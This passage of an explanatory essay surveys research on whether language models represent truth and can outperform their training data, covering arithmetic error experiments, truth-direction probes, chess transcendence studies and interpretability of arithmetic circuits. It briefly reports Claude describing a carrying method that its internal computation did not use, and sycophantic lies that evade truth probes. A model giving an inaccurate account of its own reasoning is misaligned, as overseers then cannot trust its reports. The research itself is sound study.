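In the easiest version, the wrong answer is the right product plus a number from a fixed table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determines which table entry to use. For example, if the table's entry for 2 is 5, the program adds 5 whenever that number ends in 2, so for 12 × 7 it writes 89 instead of 84. A model can learn this pattern. Harder versions use the sum of two or three last digits. No model learned the hardest version, which uses all the numbers in the problem. Krestnikov tested every version on problems that were not in the training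 text and scored them against the same list of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers per problem.

| How the program picked wrong answers | Corrected share, 474 million | Corrected share, 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | – |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | – |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
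| One false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers in training | 97.2% | 99.0% |

Half of the solutions were right in every row except the last, yet the share at 474 million parameters fell from about 5 points above neutral to 7 below when the errors became easy to predict. This suggests right answers gain an advantage because they follow from the problem and random errors don't. If so, the advantage should disappear for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

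The fall doesn't show that the models came to favour the false system. At 474 million parameters, the right answer was still nearly twice as probable as the wrong answer the program would have picked. A share below 50 could also mean that the model's arithmetic had become less certain, with more probability going to the other wrong answers on the list. Krestnikov had saved only the ratios of the probabilities and deleted the weights, so couldn't tell these explanations apart. The random and predictable versions also used different sets of problems.

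### Two tests of compression that failed

Krestnikov began with a theory that resembles Chiang's remark about storing a calculator instead of a million sums. The rules of algebra take up the same space however many problems they solve, while random errors have to be stored one by one. Picking one of 12 errors takes about 3.6 bits, so 5,000 problems need about 18,000 bits. The theory predicts that a model will favour right answers over random errors because they compress better, but won't favour them over a false rule that is equally short. The main results fit this, but the theory also predicts that the advantage of right answers will grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

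The first test of that prediction used up to ten false rules for each type of problem, and the program picked one at random each time. The right answer won 47 per cent of single comparisons when there was one false rule, 79 per cent when there were two and 90 per cent when there were ten. The share rose only because adding rules divided the same probability among more wrong answers. Corrected for this, it was 47.9 per cent with one rule, 47.8 with two and 38.7 with ten. An earlier version of the paper had presented the uncorrected figures as its main evidence, but Krestnikov withdrew the argument.

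The second test used one false rule, which adds a number from a table to the first product in a problem. A longer table makes the rule longer to describe. With tables of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, the corrected shares at 86 million parameters were 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent, so making the false rule more complicated did not favour the right answers. Storage was probably not scarce in these experiments, because even the smallest model could hold more than 12 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

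The table with only one number was an unexpected exception. Its rule is consistent, because it adds the same amount every time, yet the right answers got 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. The rule falsifies only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Models didn't filter out consistent errors in most of the cases tried, but we can't say they never do.

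The method is also hard to extend to ordinary writing, because calculating the corrected share requires a complete list of possible errors. For Wikipedia paragraphs with a single name to replace, the list had about 2,800 entries, and even a model trained only on the real paragraphs gave the right name a share of no more than 5.6 per cent. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text.

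### Writers who are usually right

Real text also contains clues about who is writing, which Krestnikov's corpus deliberately left out. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models use these clues to group writers. A public health agency and an encyclopedia cover different subjects, but they may share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that treats them as one kind of source, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona, can apply what it learns about one writer's reliability to another.

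One test of this used Alpaca, an early open model that follows instructions. Training it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent. Training it on false answers lowered the share to 10 per cent. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

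Some of the effect might come from the model learning to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often correct. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers reduced it to 31 per cent. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new subjects is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

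For a cleaner test, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on sums by invented writers. Each symbol in the sums had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random as the true one. They showed the models one writer using the true meanings of three symbols, then had the models predict that writer's answers with a fourth. If the training text included other writers who were truthful about all four symbols, the models predicted true answers. If the other writers were each truthful about different symbols, the models predicted false answers, even though the training text included the fourth symbol's true meaning.

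The researchers could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal numbers just before it replied, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. They suggest that the model works out both answers and then picks the one that suits the writer. This might be why a little training can make a model more truthful, since the training only has to change which answer the model picks.

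These experiments support Owain Evans's sketch of weighted voting, and so weaken the strict form of the truth claim. But the "true" meanings were chosen at random, so the small models can only have learned that some writers agree with one another. Writers who shared a consistent set of false beliefs would form a persona just as well.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show that a model might not need clues from style. They suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model can predict text better if it keeps track of whether the passage so far has been true. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2 per cent of the events mentioned as definitely not having happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. The researchers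 also gave Llama 3 8B a fact to complete after either two true sentences or two false ones. The correct answer was about four and a half times less likely after the false sentences than after the true ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small models on pairs of invented facts, in which either both facts were true or both were false. The models first memorised the usual answer for each subject, and only much later developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones. As in the experiment with invented writers, "true" here means only the answer that appears most often with a subject in the training data.

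### A direction for truth

To look for a signal of this kind in large models, researchers use probes. At each step of its calculation, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which we can think of as a point in space. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to sort these points, for example into true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that for Llama 2 models one of the simplest methods worked well:

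truth direction = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

A new statement counts as true if its activations lie far enough along this direction. In the two larger models, a direction found from comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, although the two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false.

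The direction could measure only how likely a sentence is, so Marks and Tegmark designed some of their tests to rule this out. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability, which would make the sentence false. For negated sentences about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89, so the more likely sentences were usually false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sentences like these, while the best truth probes still worked. The models must therefore represent something about a statement's truth beyond how likely its words are.

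Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations while the model classified statements as true or false. In Llama 2 13B, adding a truth direction found from sentences about cities moved the output for false Spanish translations 85 per cent of the way to the usual output for true ones. Subtracting the direction from true translations moved the output 97 per cent of the way to false. So the model uses information about truth, at least when it is prompted to classify statements. But a direction based only on likely and unlikely text also had a large effect, moving the outputs 70 and 54 per cent of the way respectively, possibly because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in plain sentences about translation.

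The probes can't show that the models track truth rather than consensus. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limit in their own results. They used simple, uncontroversial statements, and a statement like "Paris is in France" is both true and widely believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction separating falsehoods people believed in a past era from falsehoods they didn't is almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that past belief in a statement doesn't make the probe more likely to classify it as true. Today's consensus is harder to separate from truth because researchers usually rely on it to label their examples.

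### Where the probes stop working

Later work has found that truth directions are less general than they first seemed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer, or stage of calculation, of four models with up to 9 billion parameters. In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities got almost every negated sentence wrong. It had apparently learned which cities and countries go together, as a critic would expect of a summary of text. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

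Probes also had trouble with statements that require several steps. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was in the model but in a different direction. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of showing it the statement alone, also changed the direction a great deal. Poulis and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently, and that their simple probes would miss truth stored in a more complicated form.

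*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models it tested, which suggests that these directions develop as models improve. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), however, reports that probes became less accurate after superficial changes to a statement's wording or format. It concludes that models represent a statement as true or false according to how closely it resembles their training data. This is good evidence for part of the statistical gist view, but resemblance alone does not easily explain the results on negated sentences, where the more likely text was usually false.

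*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that both findings can be right, because a model has some directions that separate true statements from false ones on nearly every subject and others that do so on only one. Its probes carried over well between most kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth.

### What "no conception of truth" can mean

Farrell and colleagues are right about "no conception of truth and falsity" if they mean that pretraining optimizes for prediction and not separately for truth. As a result, a consistent false rule usually did as well as the true one in Krestnikov's models, and whatever advantage the right answers had seems to come from being predictable.

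But if they mean that nothing inside a model separates true statements from false ones, the probes are strong evidence against the claim. The phrase therefore also doesn't fully explain hallucination, because a model can represent a statement as false and still produce it. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may work differently. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the general probes failed on sycophantic lies, and post-training had moved the model's representations of these lies further from those of other kinds of falsehood. The training that makes assistants more accurate about superstitions may therefore also make some of their false statements harder to detect.

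Farrell and colleagues also describe a more demanding kind of truth-seeking, in which people and animals act on a changing world and revise their beliefs when they find new evidence. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do the same. Neither the probes nor Krestnikov's experiment tests this ability, because the models in both cases learned from a fixed body of text and have no way to check it.

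## A chess model that outplays the players it learned from

When wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can be the most common one even if most people answer wrongly. A model that only imitates people might therefore do better than any of them, which would make the ceiling claim false. Chess is a good test of this because game results measure skill.

An early sign came from Maia, a family of chess programs that learn to predict human moves. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues described nine versions in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each of which learned from players at one level on the free chess site Lichess. They noticed that the programs played better than those players, and compared the 1100-level version to "a committee of 1100-rated players". In May 2024 Lichess rated that version at 1432 in blitz games, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in the slower classical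 games. For scale, the average player is rated around 1500, and by the usual formula a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent.

### Nearly 500 points above the cap

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this observation in *Transcendence*. They started with about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained one model only on players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each model was a transformer with 50 million parameters that processed games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The models were not given the board, the rules or any player's rating.

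The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels. First, Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 played several hundred games against Maia bots on Lichess and earned ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each model then played 100 games against each level. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. At temperature 1, they did not exceed their caps. The model capped at 1500 didn't clearly exceed its cap at any temperature.

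These ratings are indirect, since they depend on Stockfish's ratings, which depend on Maia's. *Transcendence* also gives a slightly lower figure of about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. But the error would have to be more than 400 points for that model to be only as good as the best players it learned from, so the ceiling claim is false for this model at least.

### What an exact copy of the crowd would score

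Zhang and colleagues say a model achieves transcendence if it earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data. An expert here is anyone whose moves are in the data, even a weak player. The reward could be the chance of winning after a move.

Suppose that there are k experts, and that expert i plays each move in a given position with probability fᵢ. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move for any position, a model with unlimited data minimizes its cross-entropy loss by learning the average of their distributions:

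f(move | position) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(move | position)

Sampling from this average at temperature 1 is like picking an expert at random before every move and playing what that expert would play. The model's average reward R is therefore the average of the experts' rewards:

R(f) = (1/k) × Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the highest R(fᵢ)

The most defensible form of the ceiling claim is that, under these assumptions, a perfect imitator never beats the best expert, because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

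The argument fails at lower temperatures, because the model increasingly plays the move that would win a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always playing that move earns more on average than the best expert does, then sampling at any low enough temperature does too. In a shorter account, also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) imagine a beginner playing in front of a hall of 1000-rated players who all shout advice. Any one of them will sometimes overlook an attack on the queen, but most of the others will see it. If the beginner always follows the loudest advice, he plays better than anybody in the hall.

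This picture is incomplete because nearly every chess position after about move 15 is new, so there are no recorded votes to count. The model has to estimate what the players would do in a position none of them has reached, which takes more than a table of past moves.

The researchers also analysed 100 games by the model capped at 1000 to see where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but the gain was much larger in a few positions. This fits the story about the hall, because a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder.

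### One blunder that nearly half the players like

If players choose the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time and each of six bad moves 10 per cent of the time, the best move easily wins the vote, as Canberra did against the six wrong cities.

Now suppose the position contains a trap. Forty per cent of players still find the best move, but 45 per cent make the same tempting blunder, and 3 per cent choose each of five other bad moves.

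| Temperature | Best move, scattered errors | Best move, shared blunder | The shared blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 24% | 76% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The players are equally accurate in both positions, and so is a model that samples at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, the model always plays correctly in one position and always blunders in the other. Adding more games by the same kind of player would not help, because those players would still choose the blunder 45 per cent of the time. Krestnikov's consistent false rules had a similar advantage over scattered errors.

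Real players do make the same blunders as each other. Anderson and colleagues report that when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen undefended, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one of their positions, only the versions of Maia for weaker players, rated below about 1500, predict a tempting but wrong pawn move.

If errors really are random, the crowd can be very weak. Suppose that ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions, and otherwise choose at random among 20 legal moves. In any position one player knows the answer and nine guess, so the best move gets

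1/10 + 9/10 × 1/20 = 14.5 per cent

and every other move gets 4.5 per cent. Each player is right only 14.5 per cent of the time, but greedy decoding is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect in text. They invented about 54,500 facts about fictional people and places, then simulated writers who each knew a random share of those facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When 100 writers each knew 20 per cent of the facts, a small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual writers.

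Critics may be right that a model only aggregates what people write, but it doesn't follow that the model can't outperform those people. Always giving the most common answer would let a model outperform all its sources wherever their errors were varied enough.

### Condorcet's jury

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, which describes such votes, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. In chess,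 where there are many possible moves, the right move can win with less than half of the vote.

Independence is hard to achieve. Jurors who never speak to one another can still all believe the same lying witness, and people who learned the same method tend to make the same mistakes. If we consider only cases with the same shared influences, the remaining errors might be independent, as the theorem requires. But when a witness lies, each juror is probably wrong more often than right, so a bigger jury makes a wrong verdict more likely. In chess, a trap can mislead many players in the same way. According to the encyclopedia entry, very large groups are therefore not infallible.

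Even a weak correlation takes away most of the benefit of numbers. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n correlated voters is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

where γ is the correlation between any two voters. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. This need not make the majority wrong. If the shared influences never push the voters' accuracy below one half, the majority still converges on the truth, only more slowly. If they sometimes do, the chance of a wrong majority in a very large group equals the chance of meeting such a case.

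When language models vote, errors they share can make the majority much less accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent predicted if the models' errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, about 10 points above the average model but below the best one, which scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer that one or more models had given. These votes were between trained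 models, and the people who write web pages may make more varied errors. But the results show that a vote can beat most of its members without achieving transcendence.

### Why strong players are harder to beat

Zhang and colleagues think that the model capped at 1500 failed to improve on the players it learned from because their moves were less varied. They write that a 1000-rated player resembles a "noisy 1500 rated player", but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games. The moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

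This supports their explanation only weakly. The common positions are mostly openings and endgames, so the measure leaves out much of the middle of the game, where many blunders happen. It also doesn't separate agreement on good moves from agreement on bad ones. And since all three models ended up near 1500, they may simply have reached the limit of what a small network can do when it plays from text without a board.

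Later ratings suggest that the models themselves are part of the problem. Anderson and colleagues wrote that every version of Maia plays above the level of its training games, but in April 2026 the version trained on games by 1900-rated players had a Lichess blitz rating of only 1686. It learned from players rated 800 points higher than those the 1100 version learned from, yet its blitz rating was only about 250 points higher than the 1100 version's in 2024.

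Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, also found that training on stronger players' games helped only a little. A chess transformer trained on games by players rated at least 1800 scored 1837 against a weakened Stockfish. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised its score only to 1890. Badanin warns that these scores are not on the Lichess scale, so we can't use them to judge whether the model outplayed the people it learned from, but the gain is small compared with the difference between the two groups of players.

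A likely reason is that strong players calculate several moves ahead, while these models choose a move without search. Voting can remove careless slips, but it can't make up for calculation that the model is unable to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues describe their own result as "just denoising of errors" and say that it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

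The researchers also lowered the temperature of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models' answers improved. This shows that random sampling reduces accuracy, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

### A lawyer and a cryptographer

Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill denoising" for the removal of scattered errors, and they describe two other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. One is skill selection, in which the model benefits because people write more about what they know.

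Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60 per cent. But if nine tenths of the writing on each field comes from the person who knows it, a model that samples at temperature 1 gets

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent

in both fields. It beats both writers without lowering the temperature. The proof that an exact imitator can't do this assumed that every expert was equally likely to have supplied each answer, and here that isn't so. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that the one who is better on a question must, on balance, also be the likelier one to write about it.

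In simulations, a model trained on text by writers who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts could reach nearly perfect accuracy, if there were enough writers and they mostly kept to what they knew. Accuracy fell when they wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

Selection can also correct a shared misconception, which ordinary voting can't do. If 90 laypeople share a mistaken belief about the law and write one page each, while ten lawyers write 20 correct pages each, there are 200 correct pages and 90 wrong ones. The simulations are weaker evidence for this case, because Abreu and colleagues do not describe giving the uninformed writers the same wrong answer. Selection explains how a chatbot can know more than any one author, but the right answer still has to be in the text.

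### An answer that nobody wrote down

In skill generalisation, no single writer knows the answer. Suppose one writer knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider is the head of government there. Neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, and no page in the training text links Glimmerhold to Voidstrider, so a vote among the writers can't produce the answer.

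Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts like these and up to 80,000 examples of two linked facts known to the same writer. They then asked it questions that required facts from different writers. Always guessing the most common answer of the right kind, such as the person who most often appears as a head of government, would have scored 20 per cent. The model scored 34 per cent, or 37 per cent when the single facts appeared in more varied wording. It scored over 60 per cent when it could name the connecting place before answering.

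Their explanation resembles Chiang's point about storing a calculator instead of a million sums. A procedure for looking up one fact and then another is a shorter solution than a list of all the linked pairs, once the pairs in the training text outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the length of the procedure.

Here there were 80,000 linked pairs and about 54,500 single facts, yet the model missed two thirds of the questions when it had to answer immediately. Its single-fact answers were almost all correct, so it had trouble combining the facts. The model did better than guessing, though only modestly. That is evidence against the ceiling claim, and this evidence doesn't depend on errors cancelling out.

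### Learning from lost games

Imitating players can't teach a model to avoid the trap in which 45 per cent of them choose the same blunder, because the blunder is the most likely move in the data. A model that trains on the results of games it plays can learn that the move loses.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried this with a strong chess network that had learned to imitate a program which searches many moves ahead. They had the network play against itself without searching and adjusted it according to the results, using a penalty to keep it from abandoning moves the original network rated highly. After about two thousand training steps, its score rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77 to 81 per cent on puzzles that require a checkmate in four moves. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

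These gains are small, and the network learned from a program, so the experiment does not show a model overtaking human players. But training on results did correct some errors that a vote would repeat. In 71 per cent of the puzzles that the original network failed, the winning move was its second choice, as when the best move has 40 per cent and a blunder has 45. The training moved some of these second choices into first place. It recovered none of the winning moves to which the original network had given less than about 5 per cent, probably because the network rarely played them and so had little chance to learn that they won.

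## What models compute inside: addition, board games and orbits

Nearly every chess position after the opening is new, so a model that plays well there can't just be counting past moves. One explanation is that the most efficient way to predict a text is sometimes to compute whatever produced it. Chiang made this point with his example of the calculator. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that having to predict the next token can organise a network's activity into something that works like a calculation. Ruis and colleagues found indirect support for this in the documents that influenced their models' sums. Other researchers have found more direct evidence by examining what networks compute internally.

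### Nine o'clock plus five hours

The most complete account of this kind is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In modular addition the numbers wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 7 comes after 6.

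By studying the weights, the researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number at an angle on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

On a clock with 30 degrees to the hour, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for the first angle, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the second. The formulas give

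cos(a + b) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which is the point at 60 degrees, or two o'clock. To turn this point into an answer, the network compares it with every candidate c:

score(c) = cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c

The score is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one o'clock and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock on the opposite side.

With 113 positions on the circle instead of 12, the next number along would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network separates them by using five circles at once. Adding 1 moves the point 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. If the circles count equally, its total is 5, while the next number along totals about −2.

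Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Deleting everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the signal had been making the predictions worse. The training data consisted of sums and answers, with no trigonometry.

### Why the network stopped memorising

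Before it used this method, the network memorised the training sums in its first 1,400 passes over them. It still did badly on sums it hadn't seen until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

The network changed gradually, although its test results improved suddenly. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different points in training and measured how this affected the network's performance on the training sums. Early on, the network did not use the frequencies. Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, removing them hurt performance more and more, so the network was already moving from stored answers to circles while its test results stayed poor. The test results improved only when it lost the stored answers.

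Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training, probably caused the switch from memorised answers to circles. The circles need smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok. Better prediction can't explain the switch, because the memorised answers already gave a very low loss on the training sums. A lack of space can't explain it either, because a list of 3,831 answers takes about 26,000 bits, and a network with roughly 227,000 weights could hold about 800,000 at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

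This qualifies Chiang's argument. Training favoured computing the sums over remembering them here because it penalised large weights. Nanda and colleagues also found that when they supplied more of the possible sums, performance on seen and unseen sums improved together. Language models are probably closer to this second case, since they are trained on far more text than they can store.

The circles have also appeared elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric formulas in a network that adds pictures of numbers and produces a picture of the answer. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same sums.

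Multiplication seemed messier for some time, because the network appeared to use a little of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network turns multiplication into addition, much as a table of logarithms does. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which leaves 5 after subtracting 7.) Once the analysis used these powers, it found only a few clean frequencies. A network's computation may therefore look messy only because nobody has found the right way to describe it.

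### 36 + 59 inside Claude

A network that only adds is very different from a chatbot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers.

The researchers used a method called circuit tracing. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they built a substitute model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They then traced which features influence which others as the model produces an answer. Because the substitute only approximates Claude, they tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When the researchers suppressed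 the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude completed it with Sacramento.

Claude computes 36 + 59 along several paths at the same time. One path estimates the sum's rough size. It combines a number near 36 with another near 60 and produces a sum near 92. Another path computes only the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table and links "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Neither path could give the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

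Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the school method, which is how people usually explain such sums in writing, but the researchers found no sign of it in the calculation. The statistical gist view therefore fits Claude's explanation well but its arithmetic poorly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude's explanation differs from its calculation because a model learns to explain by imitating explanations, while it learns to add from whatever changes to its weights improve its predictions.

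The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In a list of astronomical measurements, it was active when Claude had to predict the end, minute 45, of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 came out. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead, which is what we would expect if it was adding and is hard to explain as recall of a stored citation.

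These examples were selected from cases where the analysis worked. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even those accounts cover a small fraction of what happens in the model.

The company Goodfire found a similar mechanism in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* locates an "addition module" in one layer that handles ordinary sums, days of the week and months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents each number on several circles, much as Nanda's small network does. The number 17 is at position 1 on a circle of 2, position 2 on a circle of 5, position 7 on a circle of 10 and position 17 on a circle of 100. The module adds separately on each circle. Goodfire suspects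 that positions on the largest circle are imprecise, so the model needs the smaller circles to tell 17 from 16 and 18. If so, this is close to how Claude adds, with one part computing the rough size of the answer and another its last digit.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models add, subtract, multiply and divide. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of small rules that each cover some of the cases, rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

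The researchers concentrated on Llama 3 8B. To find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and checked whether the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons in the layer, were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic performance. They then recorded when each of these neurons was active. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. The researchers could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to such a rule.

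Together, such rules might produce a right answer. Suppose one group of neurons favours answers from 150 to 180, another answers from 140 to 160, and a third answers ending in 8. The only number all three favour is 158, which is correct, although no group has subtracted anything.

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that the rule covers, and by less on other sums. Each sum relies on several rules at once, so accuracy didn't collapse. They also looked at versions of another model, Pythia 6.9B, saved during its training. The rules had built up gradually, with no sign of the late switch to a better method that Nanda and colleagues saw in their small network.

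The findings of Nikankin and colleagues probably contradict the work on Claude and Llama 3.1 less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 carries the same sort of information as Claude's path for rough size, and a neuron for even numbers plays the same role as the circle of 2. Lindsey and colleagues themselves call Claude's paths heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they looked for rules people would recognise, so they could have missed a pattern that ties the rules together, as earlier researchers missed one in multiplication.

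A method that works for every number is still different from a set of rules with gaps. The small network got nearly all of the 12,769 sums right. Llama 3 8B makes mistakes, which Nikankin and colleagues traced mainly to rules that add too little to the right answer's score. Its vocabulary may be part of the cause. Llama 3 represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't show that 226 contains a 6, and it would struggle to use the school method, which goes digit by digit. All these results concern answers that a model gives immediately, and a model that writes out its working can use a longer procedure.

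### A board that the model never saw

Just as written arithmetic reflects a calculation, a record of a board game reflects a position that changes with every move but isn't shown in the record. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked in *Emergent World Representations* whether a model that reads only lists of moves would keep track of the position.

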